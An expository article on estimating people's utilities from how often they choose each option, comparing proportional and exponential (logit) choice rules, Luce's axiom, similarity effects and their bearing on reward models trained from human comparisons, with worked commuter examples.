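# Inferring human utilities from how often people choose each option

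## What is inferred, and from what

Economists, psychologists and designers of AI systems often estimate how much people value their options from how often they choose them. Suppose that 100 commuters can cross a river by bridge, tunnel or ferry, and that 60 take the bridge, 30 the tunnel and 10 the ferry. If people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility, then the bridge is worth twice as much to the commuters as the tunnel, and six times as much as the ferry. In decision theory, utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone, or how much they want it. These ratios depend on the assumption of proportionality, which is only one of several ways to connect utilities with counts of choices.

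Nobody can observe utility directly, but choices are plentiful and easy to count, so people try to infer utility from choices. *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), by the psychologist Herrnstein, describes the economic theory that people maximise utility as "a rule for inferring utility". The theorist observes a person's choices and works back to the utilities that the person must have been maximising. Many designers of AI systems similarly estimate people's preferences from their behaviour, because "human values" is too vague a target to program. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of this practice, lists several forms of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and the developer fits a numerical reward to their comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, the developer infers a reward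 function from observed behaviour. Many designers of recommender systems presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one the user finds most rewarding.

### Choice shares and expected utilities

The *choice share* of an option is the fraction of occasions on which people choose it from a given set, or the fraction of people who choose it. Suppose 100 commuters choose between routes, one of which is a bridge. The bridge would have a choice share of 0.6 if 60 commuters took it every day and the other 40 never did, or if all 100 took it six days in ten. The same share can therefore come from firm habits that differ between people or from wavering within each person, but an observer can infer much less from firm habits about how close in value the routes are to any one commuter.

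The *choice set* consists of the options that the chooser knew of and could have taken. If only 20 of the commuters have heard of the ferry, its 10 passengers are half of those who could have chosen it, so its 10% share badly understates its appeal. False beliefs cause a similar problem. The decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who takes an apple because they wrongly think the banana on offer is made of wax. Their choice is not evidence that they prefer apples to real bananas.

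The *expected utility* of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Say that a clear crossing by bridge has utility 7 for a commuter, that a jammed crossing has utility 2, and that the bridge is clear on 80% of mornings. Then its expected utility is

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.

If the tunnel always has utility 3 and the ferry always has utility 1, the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are proportional to the expected utilities of 6, 3 and 1. These numbers are invented so that the proportions match.

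Expected utility theory alone does not predict shares between 0% and 100%. A commuter with expected utilities of 6, 3 and 1 who always maximises takes the bridge every morning, so its share is 100%. Intermediate shares need another source of variation, such as differences between people, mistakes or passing moods. Ryan (2019) explains in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* that models of variable choice therefore combine a utility function with an auxiliary function that converts utilities into choice probabilities. Inferring utilities from shares requires an assumption about that conversion.

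That assumption is hard to test by itself. Ryan discusses a 1998 experiment in which the economists Loomes and Sugden tested expected utility together with a conversion that depends only on utility differences. Their data firmly rejected the combination but did not show which part was wrong, and economists have disagreed about that.

### A scale without a natural zero

Even with the right conversion from choice frequencies to utilities, it might be meaningless to say that one option has twice as much utility as another. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. If someone picks tea over coffee, tea has more utility for them, but the choice gives no reason to say it has twice as much.

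Frank Ramsey partly solved the problem of measuring utility in 1926, and John von Neumann published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes von Neumann's method, which starts with two rewards and assigns utility 0 to the worse and 1 to the better. The observer then looks for a gamble between them that the person finds exactly as good as a third reward. If that gamble is a fair coin toss, the third reward has utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If it offers only a one-in-five chance of the better reward, the third reward has utility ⅕. The utilities come from the probabilities in the gambles, not from how often the person chooses each option.

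The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences which satisfy certain consistency conditions determine a utility function except for its zero and its unit. An observer can add the same constant to every utility, or multiply every utility by the same positive number, and the new figures represent the preferences equally well. The textbook compares this with temperature. The number for 20 degrees Celsius is twice the number for 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios between utilities also change with the scale, so they may not be meaningful. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same. The gap between bridge and tunnel (6 − 3) is one and a half times the gap between tunnel and ferry (3 − 1) on every permissible scale.

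The proportional assumption uses exactly the feature that preferences leave open. Each row below represents the same commuter, with the same ranking of every route and every gamble:

| Change to every utility | Bridge, tunnel, ferry | Shares in proportion to utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Multiply by 2 | 12, 6, 2 | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Add 10 | 16, 13, 11 | 40%, 32.5%, 27.5% |
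| Subtract 3 | 3, 0, −2 | None possible: 300%, 0%, −200% |

Changing the unit of utility does not affect the predicted shares, but changing the zero alters them or makes them absurd. Anyone who infers from shares of 60% and 30% that the bridge is worth twice as much has therefore chosen a zero, knowingly or not, and needs to justify it by something other than the commuter's preferences.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

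One place to look for a zero is in how outcomes feel. In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, and economists kept that meaning through the nineteenth century. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) describe in *Back to Bentham?* how the word gradually came to mean the weight an outcome has in someone's decisions. They call this *decision utility*, the utility that would account for a person's choices, and they call the older sense *experienced utility*, how good an outcome is for the person as they live through it.

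Economists had two standard reasons for defining utility by choices instead of feelings. They held that nobody can measure feelings, and that nobody needs to, because rational people who care about how they feel will choose whatever feels best. Kahneman and colleagues reject both. To show that choices aren't enough, they describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so the toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has much lower experienced utility. They report a smaller gap of the same kind in people with normal memories, who tend to choose by how they remember an episode and give almost no weight to how long it lasted.

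On this account, feelings also have a zero, a neutral point between pleasure and distress that is "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", much as water can feel neither hot nor cold to the hand. If someone could also measure distance from that point in equal units, "twice as pleasant" would mean something. This helps the commuters' observer only to a limited extent, because choice shares are evidence about decision utility and bear on experience only if people choose what will feel best. Many outcomes are also unpleasant, and a proportional rule cannot handle negative values.

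Herrnstein stressed that decision utility has its own weakness, because nothing constrains it except the behaviour from which the theorist infers it. This implies that people who shorten their lives with cocaine or alcohol must get enough utility to make up for the loss. A utility inferred only from how often people choose each option has the same problem, since it cannot distinguish what serves people well from what they are merely prone to do.

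Another source of evidence is the *reported score*, a number that a person gives to say how good an outcome is, was or would be. In the terms of Kahneman and colleagues, a score given during an experience measures instant utility, one given afterwards measures remembered utility, and one given beforehand expresses predicted utility. Any of these can differ from decision utility, so agreement between scores and choice shares should be tested.

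### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim about the commuters, the *ordering claim*, is that they choose options with higher utility more often. For choices between two options, Ryan gives it an exact form, in which one option has at least as much utility as another if and only if the person chooses it at least half the time. From shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the ordering claim gives the ranking bridge, tunnel, ferry, but not how far apart their utilities are, so it is compatible with Pareto's ordinal view of utility.

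Even this much can fail if the observer has the wrong idea of what people value. Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning within and between collective action problems*, had 193 people play an online coin-collecting game, with real money for the coins, under two different sets of rules. The players then chose which set to keep for their last turns. Earnings were highest with three cooperative rules switched on and lowest with all three off, yet players who faced that pair split evenly. Players were especially averse to a tax on ferry rides, although it paid for faster ferries and left them with more coins. Across all the choices, the fitted relation between earnings and choice shares was negative. The players may have misjudged the tax, or they may have disliked it for reasons other than coins. In the second case, shares may still have risen with decision utility, and earnings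 were a poor proxy for it. In a later experiment with 771 people, players who had joined a club for rating ferries decided after each ride whether to contribute a rating, and the frequency of their choices followed earnings closely.

The stronger *fixed-function claim* holds that one stable function converts utilities into choice shares, so an observer who knows the function can recover more than a ranking. But choices that follow one stable function can mislead an observer who assumes a different one. Ryan constructs a case in which utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person chooses an option with utility x over a worse one with utility y with probability ½ + ½x²(x − y). This probability is 0.5625 both for utilities 1 and ⅞ and for utilities ½ and 0. An observer who assumes that probabilities depend only on utility differences will conclude that the two gaps are equal. If they were, the gap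 between 1 and ½ would also equal the gap between ⅞ and 0, and those two pairs would have the same choice probability. Their probabilities are actually 0.75 and about 0.83, so no reassignment of utilities can make the choices fit the observer's assumption.

The strongest claim is the *proportional claim*, that an option's choice share equals its expected utility divided by the sum of the expected utilities of all options. Few authors state it in this strict form. *RPS(1) preferences* (Perepelitsa, 2019) does, as the starting point of a model in which a person chooses repeatedly between two gambles that cannot lose money. Perepelitsa assumes the rule rather than testing it, then lets the most recent payoff shift the probabilities of the next choice. With this change, choice shares are no longer always proportional to expected utility. For example, suppose someone who values money in direct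 proportion to its amount chooses between a sure $100 and a coin toss for $200 or nothing. The expected utilities are equal, so the strict rule gives each option half the choices, but working through the modified model gives the sure $100 a long-run share of 9/17, or about 53%. Perepelitsa also notes that the model's preferences can change when a constant is added to every utility, and uses a different function, such as an exponential, when losses are possible.

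Herrnstein's own theory, the matching law, is easily confused with the proportional claim. It holds that behaviour settles where every option in use earns the same average rate of reinforcement, the behavioural psychologist's counterpart of utility. If the commuters' 60%, 30% and 10% came about in this way, every crossing would return the same amount, and the bridge would supply six times the ferry's total return only because commuters use it six times as often. Under the proportional claim, the same counts mean that one bridge crossing is worth six ferry crossings.

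Most work connecting choice frequencies with utility uses neither of these. Tchernichovski and colleagues fitted an exponential form, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the exponential rule the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning and AI alignment. It makes an option's share proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, where β is a number for how strongly utility differences affect choices. Adding the same constant to every utility therefore doesn't change the shares. Under this rule, the commuters' 60% and 30% imply that the bridge has more utility than the tunnel, by an amount that depends on β, but don't show whether it has twice as much.

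## Choosing the rule that turns shares into utilities

An observer who has counted the commuters needs a formula for turning 60%, 30% and 10% into utilities. Write U(a) for the expected utility of an option a. The proportional rule is

share of a = U(a) ÷ (sum of U over all options in the choice set)

and the exponential rule is

share of a = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × U) over all options in the choice set).

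To run either formula backwards, the observer divides one option's share by another's, which cancels the sums. Under the proportional rule this leaves the ratio of the two utilities, so the utilities of bridge, tunnel and ferry are in the ratio 6:3:1. Under the exponential rule it leaves exp(β × (U(a) − U(b))), and taking logarithms gives

U(a) − U(b) = ln(share of a ÷ share of b) ÷ β.

The bridge has twice the tunnel's share, so its utility is higher than the tunnel's by (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β. The tunnel has three times the ferry's share, so its utility is higher than the ferry's by (ln 3)/β, or about 1.10/β.

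These answers conflict even on questions that don't depend on the zero or the unit of utility. Under the proportional rule, the gap between bridge and tunnel is larger than the gap between tunnel and ferry (3 against 2). Under the exponential rule, it is smaller, whatever β is. Suppose commuters can either take the tunnel or toss a coin that sends them over the bridge or onto the ferry. The proportional rule gives the toss an expected utility of (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5 against the tunnel's 3, so most commuters should choose the toss. With the ferry's utility set to 0, the exponential rule gives the toss 0.90/β against the tunnel's 1.10/β, so most should choose the tunnel.

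### What Luce's choice axiom supports

The usual argument for dividing by a sum comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published his choice axiom in the late 1950s. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it for a choice set A and a smaller set B inside it:

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A).

Under the axiom, the chance of choosing a from A equals the chance of choosing a from B alone, times the chance that a choice from A falls in B. While the ferry runs, 60% of the commuters take the bridge, and 90% take either the bridge or the tunnel. If the ferry closes and two thirds of all commuters then take the bridge, their choices fit the axiom, because ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6.

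The ratio form follows in a few steps, provided that every option has some chance against every other. Let B contain just a and b, and write out the axiom once for each of them. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(B, A), so the odds between a and b are the same in the large set as they are when nothing else is available. Now take any option as a yardstick, say the ferry. Give it a value v of 1, and let every other option's v be its odds against the ferry, which makes 6 for the bridge and 3 for the tunnel. In any set that includes the ferry, each option's share is then its v times the ferry's share. Since the shares add up to 1,

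p(a, A) = v(a) ÷ (sum of v over all options in A).

The formula also holds in sets without the ferry, because adding the ferry would not change the odds between the others.

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that choices determine v up to multiplication by a positive constant. The commuters' values could be 12, 6 and 2 but not 16, 13 and 11. So v has a fixed zero, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility, and the observer may be tempted to treat it as the measure of utility they wanted.

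However, the axiom doesn't connect v with the value of outcomes. The proportional rule adds the assumption that v = U, and the exponential rule adds the assumption that v = exp(β × U). Terminology can hide this step. *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (Becker and DeGroot, 1974) calls v "strict utility", so in its terms people choose in proportion to utility by definition. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) instead treats v as the strength of a person's tendency to respond, and allows it to be any positive function of value that never decreases as value rises. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a paper on how robots can predict and learn from human behaviour, also introduces the exponential as an assumption on top of Luce's.

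Luce's v can even have nothing to do with utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, when some options may have no chance of being chosen, Luce's axiom is equivalent to a two-step choice. The chooser first keeps only the options that are best according to some fixed preference, then picks among those with fixed weights. The weights may reflect past experience or mental associations unrelated to how good the options are. For example, commuters may find all three crossings equally good but, out of habit, take the bridge six times in ten, the tunnel three times and the ferry once. Their choices still satisfy the axiom.

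Gul and colleagues construct an example in which v does behave like an expected utility. Options differ in speed and comfort. The v of each combination is its speed times its comfort, and the v of a lottery over combinations is the probability-weighted average of those products. A combination with no comfort has a v of 0. Under the proportional rule, a value of 0 means that people never choose the option over one with a positive value, so anything they sometimes pick over such an alternative must have positive utility. If patients who have to undergo one of two painful treatments split 75:25, both treatments get positive values, so this zero can't be the neutral point between pleasure and distress.

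### Where the exponential rule comes from

The exponential rule has two well-known derivations that start from how a person chooses instead of from an axiom about shares. One assumes errors of judgement. People often choose differently when they face the same options again. Gul and colleagues cite an experiment by Sippel in which 11 of 12 subjects did so. Suppose that each morning a commuter's impression of each crossing equals its expected utility plus a random error, and that the commuter takes the crossing that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice shares follow the exponential rule. In a Gumbel distribution, the probability that an error is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), and the density is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

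A derivation from the Swiss university EPFL uses two properties of this distribution. First, the best of several options with Gumbel errors behaves like one option with a Gumbel error and a utility of ln(sum of exp(β × U)) ÷ β. Second, the exponential rule holds for a choice between two such options. All the alternatives to an option can therefore be treated as one, and the two-option rule gives the chance that the option is chosen over them. If β = 1 and the bridge, tunnel and ferry have utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, their exponentials are 6, 3 and 1. The tunnel and ferry together act like one crossing with an exponential of 3 + 1 = 4, so the bridge is chosen 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60% of the time. The standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/β, so a large β means small errors.

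It is harder to explain why errors should follow the Gumbel distribution. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a similar model with normally distributed errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that several error distributions exactly reproduce Luce's axiom for choices between two options, but only the Gumbel does so once people also choose among three. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for the Gumbel. For choices between two options, it hardly matters whether errors are Gumbel or normal. If commuters split 2:1 between one pair of crossings and 3:1 between another, the second gap in utility is 1.58 times the first with Gumbel errors and 1.57 times with normal errors.

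The other derivation doesn't require any particular distribution of errors. Its mathematical core is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, equal to −(sum of p × ln p). Suppose someone's choice probabilities maximise

average utility + λ × entropy,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much spread counts against utility. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another makes no difference, which requires U(a) − λ × ln p(a) to be the same for every option. Rearranging gives p(a) proportional to exp(U(a)/λ), the exponential rule with β = 1/λ. Matějka and McKay trace the link between entropy and this formula to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who in 1957 used it to reinterpret statistical mechanics. By itself it doesn't explain why a commuter would care about entropy.

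Matějka and McKay supply a reason, which is that information is costly. Their chooser does not know the payoffs at first. Before choosing, the person can investigate in any way they like, but pays λ for each unit of information, measured by how much the investigation is expected to reduce the entropy of their beliefs. They then take the option that looks best. The optimal strategy makes each option's share proportional to

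exp((U(a) + α(a)) ÷ λ),

where α(a) is larger for options that looked promising beforehand. If the person could not tell the options apart before investigating, all the α's are equal and cancel, which leaves the ordinary exponential rule.

Commuters usually know something about a crossing before they check today's traffic, so their α's will probably differ. The observer's estimate of ln 2 for the bridge's advantage over the tunnel then reflects these prior beliefs as well as utility. Even if the two crossings have equal utility, the bridge gets twice the tunnel's share when its α is higher by 0.69λ. In this model, a new option can also raise an existing option's share by changing what is worth investigating. No model that consists of utilities plus random errors allows this.

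The costly-information account also answers Pareto's objection that choices reveal only rankings. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) describes a choice between QR codes, each made of 441 squares. The chooser receives a euro for each black square in the code they pick. With unlimited time, the chooser counts the squares and always picks the best code, so an observer learns only the ranking. With a few seconds, the chooser can sample perhaps four squares from each code and will sometimes pick a worse one. These mistakes are rarer when the codes differ greatly, so their frequency indicates how large the difference is.

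However, the frequency also depends on how much time people have to decide. In this model, longer deliberation reduces the noise and so raises β. Commuters with the same utilities but half the β, perhaps because they decide in a hurry, would split roughly 47%, 33% and 19% instead of 60%, 30% and 10%. An observer using the proportional rule would conclude that these commuters value the bridge only 1.4 times as much as the tunnel. An observer using the exponential rule would make a similar error by assuming that β had stayed the same.

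### Changes of zero and unit

These derivations help explain why the exponential rule is popular, but a simpler reason is that its predictions don't depend on where the zero of utility is set. Under the proportional rule, as the commuters' case showed, adding a constant to every utility changes the predicted shares, and negative utilities can make them impossible. For two options with utilities 3 and 1, adding 10 to both moves the proportional rule's prediction from 75:25 to about 54:46.

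Under the exponential rule, adding 10 to every utility leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies every term in the formula by exp(10β), which cancels. With β at about 0.55, utilities of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%, and so do utilities of 13 and 11. The rule also allows negative utilities, because the exponential of any number is positive. However, finite utilities can't produce a share of exactly zero. If no commuter ever takes a fourth crossing, the exponential rule requires a utility of minus infinity for that crossing, while the proportional rule gives it a utility of 0.

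The exponential rule, also called the logit model, cannot separate β from the unit of utility. Multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted shares unchanged. Researchers commonly set β to 1 and estimate the rest, but Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, therefore recommends remembering that the parameter exists. Someone who splits 90:10 between two routes may care more about the difference than someone who splits 60:40, or may just make fewer mistakes, and the shares are the same either way.

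Ratios between effects on utility avoid this problem. Suppose a commuter's utility falls with each minute of travel and each dollar of toll, and the fitted values, each β times the effect on utility, are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar. Dividing one by the other cancels β and shows that a minute of travel lowers utility as much as 20 cents of toll. To learn β itself, the observer must fix the unit of utility, for example by giving two outcomes utilities of 0 and 1. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which calls the exponential rule "Luce error", describes estimating β from how strongly choice probabilities respond to differences in utility. This requires the unit of utility to be fixed already.

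### A test that can tell the rules apart

The exponential rule handles a change of zero better, but that isn't evidence about how commuters choose. Shares from a single choice set can't distinguish between the rules either, because both fit any three positive shares perfectly. The three shares must add up to 1, so only two can vary freely, and each rule has two free quantities that can be set to match them. These are two ratios of utility under the proportional rule and two differences in utility multiplied by β under the exponential rule.

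With more choice sets, the rules can fail. If the ferry closes and the commuters split evenly between bridge and tunnel, instead of 2:1, both rules are wrong, because both satisfy Luce's axiom and so require the odds to stay at 2:1. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that a suitable transformation turns Luce's formula into the exponential one. Here, that means using exp(β × U) as the utility in the proportional rule, where U is the option's utility in the exponential rule. Yellott calls two theories equivalent if every possible result of a choice experiment is compatible with both or with neither. By that definition, the two rules are equivalent for any experiment on the crossings, however many subsets of them the observer closes.

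The rules do lead to different predictions if the observer also knows how the utility of one option relates to the utilities of others. For example, the expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between their utilities. Suppose people choose outcome A over outcome B 90% of the time, so that v is 9 for A and 1 for B. The observer then offers them a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and B.

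Under the proportional rule, v is utility, so the toss has v = (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, and people should choose it 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 83% of the time. Under the exponential rule, utility is (ln v) ÷ β. Since ln 3 is halfway between ln 9 and ln 1, the toss has v = 3, and people should choose it 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. The proportional rule takes the arithmetic mean of 9 and 1, and the exponential rule takes their geometric mean. Other functions give other shares. For example, if v were the square of utility, the utilities would be 3 and 1. The toss would then have a utility of 2 and v = 4, and people should choose it 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80% of the time.

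Offering people a choice between A and the toss gives a further check. The exponential rule predicts that they choose A over the toss 75% of the time, as often as they choose the toss over B, because the two differences in utility are equal. The proportional rule predicts 9 ÷ (9 + 5) = 64%. The check also works with numbers other than 9 and 1, and with functions other than the exponential. In an earlier working paper, Ryan (2017) discusses "Fechner" models, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference in their utilities and never falls as that difference grows. All of these models predict that the two shares are equal if utilities take the expected-utility form.

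Both rules assume that each option has a stable utility and that something else makes choices vary, but the utilities themselves may vary. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) contrasts models with stable utilities with "random expected utility", in which the utility function itself is random, so A really is better for the chooser than B on some occasions and worse on others. Whenever A is better than B, a coin toss between them is also better than B and worse than A. If people prefer A on 90% of occasions, they should therefore choose the toss over B 90% of the time, and A over the toss 90% of the time.

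| Choice | Proportional rule | Exponential rule | Random expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Toss over B | 83% | 75% | 90% |
| A over toss | 64% | 75% | 90% |

The last column also fits a population in which nine people in ten firmly prefer A and the tenth firmly prefers B. The 90% is then the share of people who prefer A and doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

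All these predictions assume that people value gambles by their expected utility, which many experiments have called into question. Someone who follows the proportional rule but treats a 50% chance of A as a 25% chance would give the toss a v of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, and their choices would match the exponential column exactly. A second pair of outcomes, with v = 4 and v = 1, would give slightly different predictions. This person would choose the toss over the worse outcome 64% of the time, while the exponential rule predicts 67%. As in Loomes and Sugden's experiment, the data test the choice rule and the expected-utility assumption together, so a result of 75% supports the exponential rule only to the extent that there is independent reason to trust the expected utilities.

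### Options that resemble each other

Since both rules rest on Luce's axiom, they share its best-known weakness. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that the odds between two options can change when an option similar to one of them is added. Gul and colleagues give a version with buses of three colours and a train. A traveller who doesn't care about colour chooses the bus 60% of the time when offered any one bus and the train. With all three buses available, the traveller still takes a bus 60% of the time, so each bus has a share of 20% and the train keeps its 40%. Luce's axiom would instead keep the odds between each bus and the train at 3:2, so the train's share would fall to 2 ÷ (3 + 3 + 3 + 2) = 18%, even though the added buses differ from the first only in colour.

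The problem arises as soon as an observer inferring utilities lists the options. Suppose the bridge has an upper and a lower deck, which the commuters regard as equivalent, and the observer records them separately. Nothing about the commuters has changed, but the shares are now 30% for each deck, 30% for the tunnel and 10% for the ferry. Under the proportional rule, the inferred utility of crossing by the bridge falls from twice that of the tunnel to the same as the tunnel's. Under the exponential rule, the inferred difference in utility falls from 0.69/β to zero.

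The exponential rule handles copies correctly when every option has the same number of them, but goes wrong when the numbers differ. Yellott imagines a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then a choice from several identical servings of each. If there are equally many servings of each drink, it seems reasonable that coffee's total share should stay the same, and Luce's axiom implies that it does. Yellott proves that, among models that add independent errors from one common distribution to the utilities, only those with Gumbel errors have this property.

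Options compete most with those that resemble them, a pattern the psychologist Amos Tversky called the similarity effect. In his 1972 model, elimination by aspects, people repeatedly pick a feature and discard the options that lack it. Gul and colleagues propose a related model, the attribute rule, which applies Luce's formula to attributes. The chooser first picks an attribute with a probability proportional to its value, then picks among the options that have it. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2, the traveller picks "bus" 60% of the time, and the three buses divide that 60% between them.

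The attribute rule also covers partial overlap. Suppose a large airline flies to two equally attractive destinations, and two small airlines each fly to a different one of them. When the large airline competes with only one small airline, it gets all the travellers to the destination that only it serves and half of those to the other, or 75% overall. Luce's axiom then implies that it would get 60% when competing with both. The attribute rule gives it 50%, because it gets half of the travellers to each destination.

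An observer who uses this rule must work out which attributes matter to the chooser before inferring the values of those attributes. Gul and colleagues stress that the observer cannot determine this from the options' physical properties, because a traveller who cares about colour does not regard a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates. They derive the attributes from how choices change when the set of options changes, which requires far more data than the shares from one set. The rule can also approximate any pattern of choice that comes from maximising a randomly varying utility, so a good fit is weak evidence that people choose by attributes.

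Other replies stay closer to the exponential rule. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* treats two similar buses as a group whose errors are related. If a car and the two buses are equally good, the car's share is 1 ÷ (1 + 2^r), where r lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the buses' errors are more closely related. If the errors are unrelated, r is 1 and the car's share is a third, as under the ordinary rule. As r approaches 0, the car's share approaches a half. In Matějka and McKay's costly-information model, a chooser who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one, so adding a duplicate doesn't reduce the other options' shares. Both replies require the observer to know which options belong together.

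Bobu and colleagues designed their model, LESS, for cases where similarity is a matter of degree, such as the paths a person might take around an obstacle. (They treat each complete path as a single option.) LESS divides the exponential term for each path by the density of similar paths around it:

share of a is proportional to exp(β × U(a)) ÷ (total similarity of a to all options).

The published formula has no separate β, which is the same as setting it to 1. Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and falls off along a bell curve as features diverge. To infer utilities from shares, an observer multiplies each share by the option's total similarity before taking logarithms. For the commuters, each deck of the bridge has a total similarity of 2, because it is similar to itself and to the other deck. Its 30% share therefore becomes 60%, and its advantage over the tunnel returns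 to ln 2 ÷ β.

To test the model, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose paths across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had a good path on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. Another group had the same left path but three similar paths on the right. The exponential rule, fitted to the first group, predicted that 23% of the second would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the exponential rule's prediction but not from that of LESS.

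This is good evidence against treating each path as a separate alternative, but weaker evidence for LESS, because the second group had only 37 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the additional paths. The researchers also set the densities by hand for this comparison, counting the left path once and each right path three times. In less clear-cut cases, the answer depends on how quickly similarity decreases with distance, which they estimate from a sample of the available paths rather than from people's judgements of similarity.

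The same issue affects the training of language models on human comparisons, where nearly every answer has close paraphrases. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of someone who would choose the message "dog" over "cat" half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option should not make them less likely to choose "dog", but the standard reward models imply that it would. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that near-copies of an answer can distort the rewards that the standard method infers. It proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the data. In an experiment with language models as the judges, adding near-copies changed the standard method's results significantly more than the weighted method's.

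## Collecting the choices and estimating from the counts

After settling on a rule, the observer fixes the choice set and decides whether to follow one person over many occasions or many people on one. They then count the choices, apply the rule to the shares to estimate utilities, and work out how much of the result could be due to chance. The first two steps involve no statistics, but mistakes in them can cause larger errors than a small sample does.

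### Fixing the choice set

An option can look rejected when people simply didn't know it existed. Suppose again that only 20 of the 100 commuters have heard of the ferry, that 10 of them take it, and that everyone else splits 2:1 between bridge and tunnel. Under the proportional rule, the ferry's utility is a sixth of the bridge's if the observer counts all 100 commuters, but 1.5 times the bridge's if the observer counts only those who know all three crossings. Under the exponential rule, the same change moves the ferry's utility from 1.79/β below the bridge's to 0.41/β above it.

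The observer should therefore ask people which options they knew of, and compare each choice only with those. Even then, the 20 may not resemble the other 80, because commuters who live near the ferry landing are more likely both to have heard of the ferry and to find it convenient.

An observer who wrongly assumes that a commuter knew of a shortcut may conclude that the commuter enjoys long drives. Leaving out an option that people did know of is a milder mistake. If Luce's axiom holds, the observer can drop all the ferry passengers and still get the right odds of choosing the bridge over the tunnel. When it is unclear whether everyone considered an option, leaving it out is therefore safer.

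The options on offer also limit what the observer can learn. Suppose a commuter's utility falls with travel time and with the toll, and the observer wants to know the weight of each. If one crossing is always both faster and cheaper, the commuter takes it every time, whatever the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that for many ways of drawing pairs of options, no manageable number of comparisons recovers the weights, even if people never make mistakes. Those comparisons can still be enough to predict choices between other pairs drawn the same way. An observer who selects the pairs can recover the weights efficiently, for example by raising the toll on the faster crossing until the commuter switches.

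Finally, the observer decides which answers to allow. If people must name a single option, those who find two equally good will pick one arbitrarily, and the observer will record a preference they don't have. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. One menu, drawn at random, determined what they received. Anyone who had selected everything on it received a random item from it. Anyone who had selected only some items chose again, and lost money if they switched to an item they had left out. Participants selected both items on two-item menus 16% of the time.

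### Counts, intervals and options that nobody chose

Before combining counts from different choice sets, the observer should work out each option's share of the choices within each set. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, imagine someone who chooses between x and y ten times, but between y and z and between x and z only once each. Adding up these choices would favour x and y over z just because z was seldom available.

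Chambers and Hayashi then ask how to combine those shares into one ranking. Their main condition is that if x ranks above y in each of two datasets, it must also rank above y in the combined data. With some further conditions, this means the observer must score each option by a weighted sum of its shares. The observer has to judge how much a choice from each set should count, because the choices don't determine the weights.

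Next comes sampling error. Suppose people choose A 60 times and B 40 times. The odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and their logarithm is 0.405. The standard error of the logarithm is roughly

√(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.204,

so a 95% interval runs from 0.405 − 1.96 × 0.204 to 0.405 + 1.96 × 0.204, or from 0.005 to 0.81. In terms of odds, that is from about 1.0 to 2.2. Under the proportional rule, A may be barely better than B or more than twice as good. The same calculation gives these intervals for other counts:

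| Counts | Odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| 6,000 to 4,000 | 1.5 | 1.44 to 1.56 |
| 60 to 30 (bridge and tunnel) | 2 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
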